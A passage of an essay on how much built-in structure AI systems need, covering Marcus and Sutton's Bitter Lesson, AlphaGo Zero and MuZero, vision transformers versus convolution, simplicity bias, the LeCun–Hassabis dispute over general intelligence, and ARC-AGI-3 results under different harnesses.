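- causality
- translational invariance, which means treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

He later thought the list was too short, because it left out time and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend. The list is still very general. Nothing on it concerns food, faces or snakes, and a machine with all ten items would have far less built in than a mind with the hundreds of specialised programs that some evolutionary psychologists propose.

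LeCun rejected all ten, although he is best known for building translational invariance into neural networks through his 1989 work on convolution. As Marcus points out, LeCun concluded at the time that networks generalise better the more knowledge their designers build in.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research. Sutton thinks that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but then progress slows and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and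 the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, the methods that win in the end are those that can use more of it. He names two, search and learning, and tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries".

That rules out much of Marcus's list. But Sutton doesn't recommend a blank slate. He wants designers to build in methods for discovering such things, and he mentions without complaint that modern vision networks use convolution. His advice is also about how to do research, not about what a mind needs. A machine might need an idea of objects, as Marcus says, and engineers might still do better to let it learn one than to build it in.

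In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. Sutton's examples support only the soft reading, and he seems to accept this. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the lesson an observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next seventy years. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. But he thinks researchers who were fond of existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

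Marcus has changed less. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he said that he had always found Sutton's thesis overstated, and he took Sutton's criticism of large language models, which learn to predict text, as a sign that even Sutton had given up on them. Both criticise these models, but for nearly opposite reasons. Sutton told Patel that the models depend on a great deal of human knowledge in the form of writing, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Marcus thinks the models have too little built-in structure. Antithesis' 2026 *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* reports his view that the models need symbolic methods (explicit rules and procedures, as in ordinary programs) and that AI companies have quietly begun to add these methods.

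### Learning Go "from scratch"

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published a paper called *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, "starting *tabula rasa*". The program consists of a neural network and a tree search, which is a procedure for exploring what might follow from each move. It learns in a loop:

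1. The network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. Its settings are random at first, so its suggestions are worthless.
2. The tree search uses the rules of Go to try out moves and replies, running 1,600 simulations for each move it makes, and picks a better move than the network would have.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine who has won.
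4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

The rules get this started because they let the search reach finished positions near the end of a game and determine who won, even when the network is untrained. The network then learns to evaluate positions slightly earlier in the game, then progressively earlier ones. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

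DeepMind removed something at each stage between AlphaGo and MuZero, the last program in the series:

| Program | What the designers supplied | What they had removed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, hand-made descriptions of positions, the rules, tree search, convolution, a reward for winning | |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules, the board and its symmetries, tree search, convolution, a reward for winning | Human games and most of the hand-made descriptions |
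| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules and board of Go, chess or shogi, tree search, convolution, a reward for the result | The board's symmetries |
| MuZero (2019) | The board or screen, the available moves, tree search, convolution, a reward | The use of the rules to look ahead |

Rotating a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for a player, but chess pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind therefore removed the built-in assumption of symmetry so that it could use the same method for Go, chess and shogi.

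Marcus argues that "tabula rasa" is the wrong description because the program's innate algorithms, formats and knowledge are all above zero in his equation. DeepMind's programmers built in tree search and designed the convolutional layers to suit a Go board. The team also knew the game very well, and one member, Fan Hui, was a former European champion. Marcus thinks these programs have more specific innate equipment than people do, since people are not born knowing the rules of Go.

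He seems right about this, but "from scratch" is a fair description of how AlphaGo Zero acquired its strategy. It saw no human openings, and nobody told it which shapes are strong. It started with a good learning method and a clear test of success, and learned everything else it knew about good play.

DeepMind's measurements give some idea of how much the search contributed. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, but the search had also helped to train the network.

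Marcus also argued that the search was necessary. An earlier DeepMind program had learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, without search or built-in rules. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this program on Go, failed and not reported it. He concluded that the extra structure in AlphaGo Zero explained some of its success. The conclusion is plausible, but he had no evidence of a failed experiment.

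Marcus complained in 2018 that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game and had to rely on programmers to supply them. MuZero, a later system, looks ahead without using the rules. It learns to predict what matters about an imagined series of moves, such as the reward and who is likely to win, and uses these predictions in its search. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned 57 Atari games. During play, the game software still enforced the rules and supplied the available moves and the final result.

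In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues removed the search itself. They trained a transformer to play chess without looking ahead, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But it learned from ten million games in which Stockfish, a conventional chess program that uses search, had evaluated the positions, so the training data still supplied the results of search.

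These programs are weaker evidence about general intelligence than about single games. Patel raised with Sutton the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero had to train separately for each game. Sutton replied that the idea behind it is completely general and that DeepMind had not tried to build one agent for all the games. Even so, each trained program was specialized. According to Marcus, AlphaZero might have had to be retrained from scratch to play on a board of a different size or to lose on purpose. The method also depended on millions of practice games with a definite result, and few problems outside games allow that kind of practice.

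### Trading structure for pictures

Convolution is a very small assumption that greatly reduces what a network has to learn. Suppose a network takes in a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, and produces an output of the same size. If every pixel could affect every point of the output separately, the network would have to learn about 2.5 billion connection strengths. A convolutional filter that looks at three-by-three squares, and uses the same strengths everywhere in the picture, has to learn nine. The network also doesn't need training pictures with a cat's ear in every position to recognise one there.

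In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a model without this assumption. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into squares 16 pixels wide and learns which squares are relevant to one another. It starts with no information about which squares are neighbours. They compared it with convolutional networks from *Big Transfer* (2020), by Kolesnikov and colleagues. The table gives each type's accuracy at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, after initial training on collections of different sizes.

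| Pictures in initial training | Large convolutional network | Best vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 14 million | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| 300 million | 87.5% | 88.6% |

The transformer was more than three points behind with the smallest collection but a point ahead with the largest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias".

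Later results make this conclusion look too simple. In 2021 Touvron and colleagues reached 81.8 per cent with a similar transformer trained on only the smallest collection, partly by adding altered copies of the pictures. A network trained on cropped and shifted pictures of a cat, all labelled "cat", learns that the cat's position doesn't matter. The engineers had therefore used the data to supply much the same assumption that LeCun built into the structure of his network.

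Convolution also did not become a handicap with more data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, roughly what transformers achieve with similar amounts of computation. This is some evidence against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a program back. An assumption as broad and accurate as translational invariance seems to do little harm, though his claim may be true of detailed theories about how people play chess or hear speech.

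A learner can also have a built-in preference that evidence can override, instead of a fixed restriction. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small convolutional network with a vision transformer and penalised the combination for relying on the transformer. It therefore used the transformer only as far as the data justified, and it did well on both small and large datasets. They got a similar result with polynomials. A flexible polynomial normally does badly when fitted to few observations, as Gigerenzer and Brighton found with London's temperatures. But when Goldblum and colleagues penalised the higher powers of x more heavily, a single flexible polynomial did at least about as well as a simple one on small samples and a complicated one on large samples. So one general method can do at least part of the job for which Gigerenzer and Brighton wanted a toolbox of separate rules.

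### Where a loosely structured network gets its bias

A vision transformer has few built-in assumptions about pictures, but it still generalises, so it must have some bias. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues showed that the source of this bias is puzzling. They took 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and lorries, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. A standard convolutional network learned every random label, but it did no better than chance (10 per cent) on new pictures because the random labels had no pattern to learn. When trained on the correct labels, the same network got about 86 per cent of new pictures right, even without the usual techniques for preventing a network from memorising noise.

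So the network's structure does not stop it from learning nonsense. It could also have memorised the 50,000 correct labels separately and then labelled new pictures at random. As in the example with 19 numbers, nearly all the functions that fit the training data are useless for anything else. Since the network found a useful one, it must have favoured such functions somehow.

Goldblum and colleagues think that neural networks favour simple functions. They looked for this preference in untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with all their settings still random. The copies produced sequences of ten digits, each a 0 or a 1. A sequence like 0000000000 repeats a pattern of length one, 0101010101 repeats a pattern of length two, and most random sequences have no shorter repeating pattern. The sequences with short patterns came up far more often than the others, whereas copies with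 no preference would have produced every sequence equally often. Trained copies had an even stronger preference, which makes sense because ordinary text has a lot of structure.

The same researchers tested a larger trained model, GPT-3, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i, where i is a number's place in the sequence counting from zero, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The model gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, much as Solomonoff's learner does with longer programs. This pattern was strongest in the largest versions of the model.

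Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues suggests that a preference for simplicity is useful for many kinds of problem. They turned tables of data, including records of airline delays, into pictures in which each pixel stood for one column of the table, and trained convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions about pictures were no help, but the networks still did well. The researchers calculated that a preference for simplicity could account for almost all of this success.

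One explanation is that many of a network's possible settings produce the same simple function, while few produce any particular complicated one, so choosing settings at random favours simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with random settings is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could compute. They also cite experiments in which researchers chose settings at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that such networks generalise well. These results are compatible with the counting proof, which shows that a learner learns nothing about unseen cases if it picks functions, rather than settings, at random until one fits.

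Sutton has a different explanation. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a network's errors step by step, makes a network generalise well, and that people adjust their designs until one does. Goldblum and colleagues partly agree, because they think the training method matters much less than the network's design. If Sutton is right, the preference comes partly from researchers, who kept the designs that worked, much as natural selection did with brains.

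Two recent studies support the idea that this preference depends on the design. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues changed the spread of a network's random starting settings. If the spread is wide enough, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small changes to its input have erratic effects on its output. Its preference for simple functions then weakens, and it generalises less well on simple problems. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues found that the preference for simplicity depends on common components, such as the rule that determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, and is not inherent to neural networks. They could also build networks with a preference for complicated functions.

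This preference also differs somewhat from Solomonoff's. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether networks favour all short programs or only some of them. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it can't imitate some short programs. They also note that transformers have failed at some simple recursive problems, in which a pattern contains smaller copies of itself.

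### Priors installed by training

Designers can give a network a particular bias by training it on examples with the right structure. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started with a prior over artificial languages, each a set of strings of symbols. The prior gave more probability to languages that short combinations of basic operations could describe. They drew 25,000 languages from this prior and had a network practise learning them one after another from a few examples. After each attempt, they adjusted the network's starting settings so that it would learn the next language faster.

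The network could then learn a new artificial language from far fewer examples than an ordinary network needed. It did about as well as a program that calculates with the prior directly, but took seconds or minutes rather than up to several days. When McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on millions of words of English from recordings of people talking to children, it did only slightly better than a network without the prior, presumably because a prior matters less with so much data.

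A much cruder language is enough to help a large model. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained language models first on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one later, and then on ordinary text. A model with a billion adjustable settings reached the usual accuracy with a third less training data and generalised better on tests of grammar. Some components the model had developed for matching brackets remained important for its English grammar.

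Brackets contain no information about English words, so the model must have learned something more abstract, such as how to keep track of an item until its match appears. Marcus shares with Chomsky and Pinker the old claim that learning a language requires innate machinery for handling tree structures, in which phrases contain other phrases. The experiment suggests that such machinery helps, but that a general network can develop some of it from a simple training signal. Children don't practise with brackets, but the waves of activity in a chick's retina before it hatches may train its brain in a comparable way.

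Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network only on the output of random programs with limited running time, using no real data. The network learned to predict new sequences in a way that approximates Solomonoff induction. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) extended this by letting the source of the programs develop alongside the network.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, under No Free Lunch, these networks cannot have got their whole bias from the training data. Training can only strengthen or redirect a bias that the network already has.

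In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls artificial training data "a big mistake", arguing that any artificial world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and now business partner, adds that people have to decide which artificial data are any good, and asks who would produce the data if all the engineers went on holiday. Javed's objection applies to McCoy and Griffiths, who chose the prior, and to Hu and colleagues, who chose the brackets. It applies less to Cowsik and colleagues, whose source of programs changes as the network learns. Sutton's objection is stronger against a system that learns only from artificial data than against one that uses a little of it to prepare for real text.

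### One child's recordings

Language models learn from much more text than any child hears, so their success is weak evidence about what a child needs. Vong and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of one boy's waking hours, from a camera he wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their model learned to match what was in view with what people were saying at the time, and not with what they said at other times. It had no built-in concept of an object and no built-in assumption that a new word refers to a whole object.

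They then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's recordings, only one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It scored only about 35 per cent on unfamiliar examples, which showed objects on plain backgrounds and looked quite unlike the boy's home.

Orhan and Lake (2024) studied vision alone in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, training networks on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child. On a range of visual tests, the best networks averaged 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on over a million labelled photographs. The networks learned broad categories and could locate objects in a scene, but they relied less on objects and more on the rest of the scene than networks trained on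 the photographs.

These results count against the claim that a child must have an innate concept of objects to learn which things people call balls. But some of the child's own biases were in the recordings. He had turned his head towards whatever interested him, and his parents had talked about things he was looking at. The researchers also gave Vong's model written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of speech. And matching a word to a picture tests only a small part of Marcus's list, because it doesn't require understanding causes or what someone can do with a ball.

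### How much had to be built in by hand

The amount of code roughly measures what engineers have to supply. Goldblum and colleagues cite a vision network, close to the best of its time, whose design fits into 280 characters. That figure is a little misleading because the code, like the short command for *Hamlet*, depends on existing resources, in this case PyTorch, a large collection of ready-made tools for building networks. But neither the code nor PyTorch contains information about what a cat looks like.

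Engineers may not even need much insight to choose the design. Suppose they tested 100 million designs on 20,000 labelled pictures that none of the designs had trained on, and kept the one with the best score. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, even with so many candidates, there is a 99 per cent chance that the winner's score is within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy on pictures of the same kind. The number of pictures needed grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of designs. This method still needs a bias, since one of the candidates has to be good already and future pictures have to resemble the test ones.

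So engineers had to write little by hand, and most of that did not concern the subject the machine was learning. MuZero needed a search procedure and a reward, but no advice on strategy. The vision transformer needed its pictures cut into squares, and Vong's model needed a rule for pairing sights with words. Harder tasks may still require several items on Marcus's list, because none of these experiments tested causality or weighing costs and benefits in everyday life.

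These systems kept much more built-in bias than their short code suggests. Each kept a network design that researchers had selected over decades and a measure of success that someone had chosen. Most also learned from data that people had collected or prepared. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took out convolution and made up for it by training on more pictures. When Mingard and colleagues weakened a network's preference for simple functions, it could still fit its training data but was worse at predicting unseen cases.

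## General-purpose AI models and the dispute over the word "general"

Most of the systems in those experiments did one kind of job, such as playing board games or sorting photographs. AI companies now also build general-purpose models, in which a single neural network writes programs, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games. Many say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. LeCun thinks this aim makes no sense, because general intelligence does not exist, even in people.

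LeCun made the argument on a podcast, and it led to a public quarrel in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, where playing well means exploring a huge tree of moves and replies. People have too little memory to explore much of it, so machines easily beat them.

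Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because such a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In his view, brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He also drew a different lesson from chess, finding it amazing that people could have invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

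### Running any program and learning any pattern

Hassabis is right to distinguish general intelligence from universal intelligence, but his remark about Turing machines blurs the distinction. With enough paper and patience, a person can follow the steps of any program, so in that sense a brain can compute anything a computer can, but someone has to supply the program. Similarly, a new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it doesn't learn until someone installs a program that learns.

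Learning a pattern means finding the right program from examples. Putnam showed that no machine can do this for every computable sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. Hassabis's claim is therefore false if it means that one brain or one trained model could learn every computable pattern. It is true if it means only that each computable pattern has a program that would predict it and that a brain or computer could follow, but this much weaker claim is just as true of the laptop.

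LeCun and three other researchers replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines. They add that it would not matter if brains were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

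Hassabis's point about people inventing chess supports his case better than his appeal to Turing machines. People have worked out how to do a very wide range of things, which is all that general intelligence in the ordinary sense requires. In an interview published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. But people designed and built that gadget, after noticing that they were bad at searching through moves and working out what a good search would require.

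### Counting what a brain can represent

LeCun also has a mathematical argument that people are specialised. He gives a version of it in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, a task such as telling whether a cat is in view is a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible pattern of signals.

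Two fibres can produce four patterns: both on, both off, and one on in either order. A function can answer yes or no to each of the four, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible functions. Three fibres produce eight patterns and 256 functions. A million fibres produce 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (The transcript of the interview gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of patterns.)

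In the fuller version of the argument, LeCun compares this total with the number of functions that brains could compute. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, then 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe the whole brain. The number of different brains, and of different functions they could compute, is therefore at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵), a vanishingly small fraction of the total. LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

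The arithmetic is correct, and better estimates would hardly change it. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, which at most roughly triples the number of bits. But the count is a poor test of generality, because any finite system would fail it. To represent any yes-or-no function of its inputs, a system needs one bit for each pattern the inputs can form. LeCun's figure for the brain is enough for 51 inputs but not for 52. A machine that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) would have enough for 265 inputs, so no conceivable machine would come near a million.

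Nearly all of these functions are patternless, so the shortest description of one is a list of its outputs for every picture. They output yes for one picture and no for another that differs by a single dot, for no reason. The count gives each of them the same weight as the function that detects cats, just as the No Free Lunch theorem gives every possible problem the same weight. Being able to represent the patternless functions would not help a person with any task.

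LeCun's account of intelligence supports this reply. In both interviews he gives the example of a container of gas, whose pressure physicists can predict from its temperature and volume while ignoring the positions and speeds of the individual molecules. He told Manyika that finding the information useful for prediction, and discarding what nobody can predict, is at the root of science and probably of intelligence. If so, a mind that ignores patternless functions is doing what an intelligent mind should do. He adds that the molecules may be moving in some highly structured way that people are not equipped to notice. This is possible, but the count gives no reason to believe it.

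LeCun gives a better example of human specialisation in the podcast clip. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that always shuffled the nerve's million fibres in the same way. No information would be lost, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would arrive at distant places in the visual cortex, where most neurons connect only to others nearby. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He cites no experiment, but the prediction is plausible.

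This function has a pattern. A list of where each fibre goes would take up a little over two megabytes, about as much as a photograph, and a computer could easily use it to reverse the shuffle. A brain has plenty of room for the list but probably isn't built to learn it. So the visual cortex has an inductive bias that suits a world where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. That is evidence against universal intelligence in humans, but only weak evidence against general intelligence, because nobody's eyes are wired that way and an adult who understood the problem could build a second device to undo the first.

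### How much of the quarrel is about a word

LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He would rather call the goal human-level AI or artificial superintelligence than AGI. A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* suggests that the reasonable version of his view is "a purely terminological complaint", and that many sensible people also dislike the term AGI.

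LeCun sounds as though he accepts the conclusion of the blank-slate objection when he says that there can "never be a completely general intelligence" because of the No Free Lunch theorems. He means that no system can solve every problem, and he infers from this that any system "has to be specialized". But a system can fail to solve some problems without being specialised in the usual sense. For example, it would be odd to call a general hospital a specialist clinic because it doesn't treat horses.

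Byrnes's essay on the brain's learning and steering systems came out of a similar disagreement with the neuroscientist Blake Richards, who thought the same theorem made the idea of AGI incoherent. Byrnes answered that a system can be good at figuring out a great many things without being good at everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of arguing about a word. They reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and that the belief in human generality has led people to define AGI as an imitation of humans, which they consider far too narrow. This is a sensible worry about research priorities, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible.

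### Specialisation and No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have this if it could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, not by how many it can already perform.

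They reject most definitions of AGI on one of three grounds. Definitions that cover every computable task are not feasible. Those that refer to human abilities are inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. Those that list things a system should be able to do cannot be assessed, because the list never ends. The second objection holds only if "general" means "universal", which is the point in dispute.

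Goldfeder and colleagues base the first complaint on No Free Lunch, which they restate in terms of energy. A system with finite energy could spend it all on a few tasks, but if it spread the energy over infinitely many, each would get almost none. However, the theorem does not involve energy, and the restatement assumes that a system must learn each task separately. A child who learns to multiply can multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers without practising each pair. Solomonoff's ideal learner spreads a finite amount of weight over infinitely many programs and can still learn any pattern that one of them produces. No real system could do well at every computable task, but Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible, is a scale on which agents can score higher or lower without any of them having to reach the top.

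They also use the theorem to argue that a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that has to cover unrelated tasks, because a learner does well when its assumptions fit the problem. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was designed and trained to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would equal the best specialist at either.

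That advice doesn't follow from No Free Lunch, though it may be good engineering. Averaged over all possible problems, the specialist does no better than the generalist. Whether specialising helps with real problems depends on how much those problems have in common, which has to be tested by experiment. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental results are mixed. Training a network on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks share some structure, and can harm it when they compete for the network's capacity. Some large models deal with this competition by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as examples of specialisation, but the whole model still covers all the tasks. The same could be said of the mind that Tooby and Cosmides describe, which has hundreds of specialised programs.

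Their remaining argument is that, in the worst case, finding the best plan takes far too long for any computer. LeCun told Manyika about a 1950s program called the General Problem Solver, whose inventors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, thought it could solve any problem stated as a search. They had not realised how quickly searches grow. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities, about 61 million billion. A system that deals with only one kind of problem can use shortcuts suited to that problem.

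This rules out a general method that always finds the best answer in a reasonable time, but not one that usually finds a good answer. A salesman who always drives to the nearest unvisited city will rarely take the shortest route, but his route will generally be much shorter than one chosen at random.

### Learning speed and what a learner already knows

Speed of learning is reasonable to measure, but it can mislead on its own. If a Spanish speaker and someone who speaks only Japanese both take six months to learn Italian, they learned at the same speed, but the Japanese speaker had much more to learn. A phone that comes with an Italian dictionary and grammar installed needs no time, but it hasn't learned anything.

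François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the first of the ARC tests, proposed a definition in 2019 that takes this into account. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, relative to three things:

- its priors, meaning what it had built in before it started
- its experience, meaning how much practice or data it has had
- the difficulty of generalising, meaning how far the tasks differ from what it has practised

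By this definition, a chess program that needs millions of games to become a master is less intelligent than a child who needs a few thousand, even if the program beats the child. The definition also excludes a blank slate, since under it every learner has priors and a fair comparison has to allow for them.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's. However, they consider it a contradiction to call human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, as he does, and they reject his view that tests should compare machines with people. But they measure how fast a system learns "new" tasks, and nobody can tell how new a task is to a system without knowing what the system started with. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, although they need to decide this to choose what to test.

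The ARC tests are designed to make everyone rely on the same priors. A puzzle that assumed nothing would be impossible, since no learner can generalise without some bias, but one about Shakespeare would favour people who had read him. The puzzles therefore require only the core knowledge on Spelke's list, such as basic ideas about objects and number. They contain no words and require no facts about the world. The aim is for people from any culture to start on roughly equal terms, so that the score depends on how well each person learns during the test.

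This choice is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it makes the test specific to human intelligence. An intelligent creature that did not naturally divide a scene into objects might do badly on the test and still learn quickly in its own surroundings. The test works equally well whether core knowledge is innate, as Spelke argues, or learned by every child in the first year.

### How models did on ARC-AGI-3

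The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the aim is, and how to achieve it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with that baseline.

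When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

Engineers call this software a harness. It shows the model the current state of the game, passes on the model's move, and controls how much of the earlier record the model can see. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that the model's developer designed, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and summarises the record when it becomes too long.

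ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it replies:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement in a few months.

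In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff had already complained that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They estimate that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra show the same effect.

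### What the harness adds

The second harness gives the model a better memory of its own reasoning, which would be just as useful for writing a program or planning a holiday. It contains no rules for the games, no advice on strategy, and no explanation of what a wall or a key is. In terms of Marcus's equation, it adds to the algorithms and formats that a system starts with and leaves its knowledge unchanged. The 37-point gap is therefore evidence that a general learner can need a lot of built-in structure, and that this structure need not be specific to any subject.

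It is less clear which score is the right one. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows comparisons between different companies' models. But the human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next without having to rely on notes, so the second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people. OpenAI's staff also say that their models train with these features, so removing them tests a model in conditions it is not adapted to.

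With the second harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models grasp how a game works, they play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, since a machine might need far more exploration to solve a game. The models are less efficient in cost. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished.

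ARC Prize also tried Astra with a third harness, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to check those predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this result is not comparable with theirs. But it bears on the claim that specialists always win, because it shows that a general system can make a specialist when one would be better at a task. Each of these programs was a narrow specialist, and a general-purpose model wrote them when it needed them, much as people who are bad at searching through chess moves built chess computers.

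The games test a small part of what people can do. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. Such training would count as experience under Chollet's definition, but test scores do not correct for it.

### Uneven abilities

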